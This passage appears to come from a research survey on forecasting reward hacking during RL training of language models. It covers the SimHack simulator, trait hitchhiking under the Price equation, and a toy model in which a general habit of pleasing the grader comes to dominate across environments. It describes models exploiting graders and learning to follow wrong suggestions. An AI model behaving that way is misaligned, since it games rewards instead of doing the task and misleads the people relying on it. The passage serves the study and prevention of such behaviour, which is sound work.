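steps. With η·Δ = 0.05, this takes 92 steps from a rate of 1% and 138 steps from 0.1%. Making the exploit ten times rarer thus delays the onset by only half, while halving its advantage doubles the time. The advantage also changes during a run, since an exploit gains less when the model can already solve the problem honestly.

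Best-of-n can measure p and the initial reward advantage, but its results don't depend on the learning rate or the order of problems. Deng and colleagues found that learning rate and problem order both affected the onset, even with the same starting model. The onset also varied between runs with the same recipe, so the researchers forecast a distribution of onset times.

The simulator, SimHack, tracks three probabilities for each problem: that a response is correct, that it uses the exploit, and that it does neither. At each step it draws simulated responses for the problems in the batch, then updates the probabilities using a rule taken from real training runs. The rule includes how results on one problem affect behavior on others, which a separate best-of-n experiment on each problem can't measure.

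Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and tested it on eight new recipes for the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. When five real runs of each recipe were used to predict the median of five other runs, the error was 23.5%. The simulator can do better because runs vary, which makes the median of five a noisy estimate, while the simulator combines information from all its reference runs and can generate 100 runs per recipe.

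The simulator also helped choose the order of problems, and in real runs the chosen orders let training continue 96.6% longer before hacking took over. Putting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, and so did drawing more responses per problem. The second result is consistent with the advantage of small groups in the puzzle-world experiments, because those experiments held the total number of attempts fixed, while here the onset of hacking is measured in training steps.

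SimHack therefore forecasts the target run before it starts, but it still depends on earlier training. It needs initial samples from the new model, full training records from reference runs in the same environment with problems from the same pool, and a detector that recognizes the exploit. If a model found a different way to cheat, the detector could count it as a correct answer or an ordinary failure, and the simulator would have no data on how that exploit spreads. The method is best suited to developers who run many similar training runs and can reuse the smaller ones as references.

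### Traits that spread without earning reward

A behavior can become more common even if the reward ignores it, as response length did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and response, the equation is

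change in the average trait = Cov(ω, trait),

where ω is the ratio of a response's probability after an update to its probability before. The equation is exact for any update, including one that carries over from other prompts. With a small exponential-weights step, ω is about 1 + η·(r − average r), and the earlier RL formula follows.

In a small simulation with 16 possible responses to each prompt, a trait correlated with quality became more common even though it earned no reward. A trait that none of the responses had could not spread. For a language model, the traits that can spread are similarly limited to those found in the policy's effective support, meaning the responses it is likely enough to produce in practice.

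Soubki and colleagues also trained a model with 500 million parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right, then tested whether the model would follow wrong ones. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion.

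Best-of-n on the test questions would have given the opposite forecast. All the suggestions there were wrong, so selecting correct answers could only have made the model follow suggestions less. But on the training questions, following suggestions often earned reward. If a model guesses evenly among four options, choosing the suggested one has a covariance with reward of 3/16 when the suggestion is right and −1/16 when it is wrong. The average is positive when suggestions are right more than a quarter of the time. A developer should therefore calculate the covariance on the training prompts, even if they are concerned about behavior on other prompts.

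The Price equation closely tracked the change in how often models followed wrong suggestions. But calculating ω requires the model's weights from both before and after each update, so the result explains a run step by step but doesn't forecast it. A forecast made before training has to replace ω with a guess based on the reward, and that guess leaves out any effect that updates on one prompt have on responses to another.

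Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it across several RL pipelines. The variety of training environments may also matter, because a strategy that works in many environments can be reinforced in all of them. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rarer than other strategies.

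Suppose a trick that works in only one environment appears in 5% of responses before training, and a general habit of working out what the grader wants appears in 0.1%. Each update in an environment multiplies the odds of both by e^0.02 relative to ordinary responses. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, both odds have grown by a factor of e^20, so the trick is still about 50 times as common as the habit. If the run divides the 1,000 updates among ten environments, each with its own trick, the odds of each trick grow by a factor of only e^2, or about 7. The habit's odds still grow by e^20 if all updates carry over, and the habit comes to dominate in every environment.

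In both cases, a developer who sampled from the starting model would find that each trick's covariance with reward was almost 50 times the habit's. Whether the habit overtakes the tricks depends on how much of each update carries over between environments, which the developer could measure only by training the model at least briefly.
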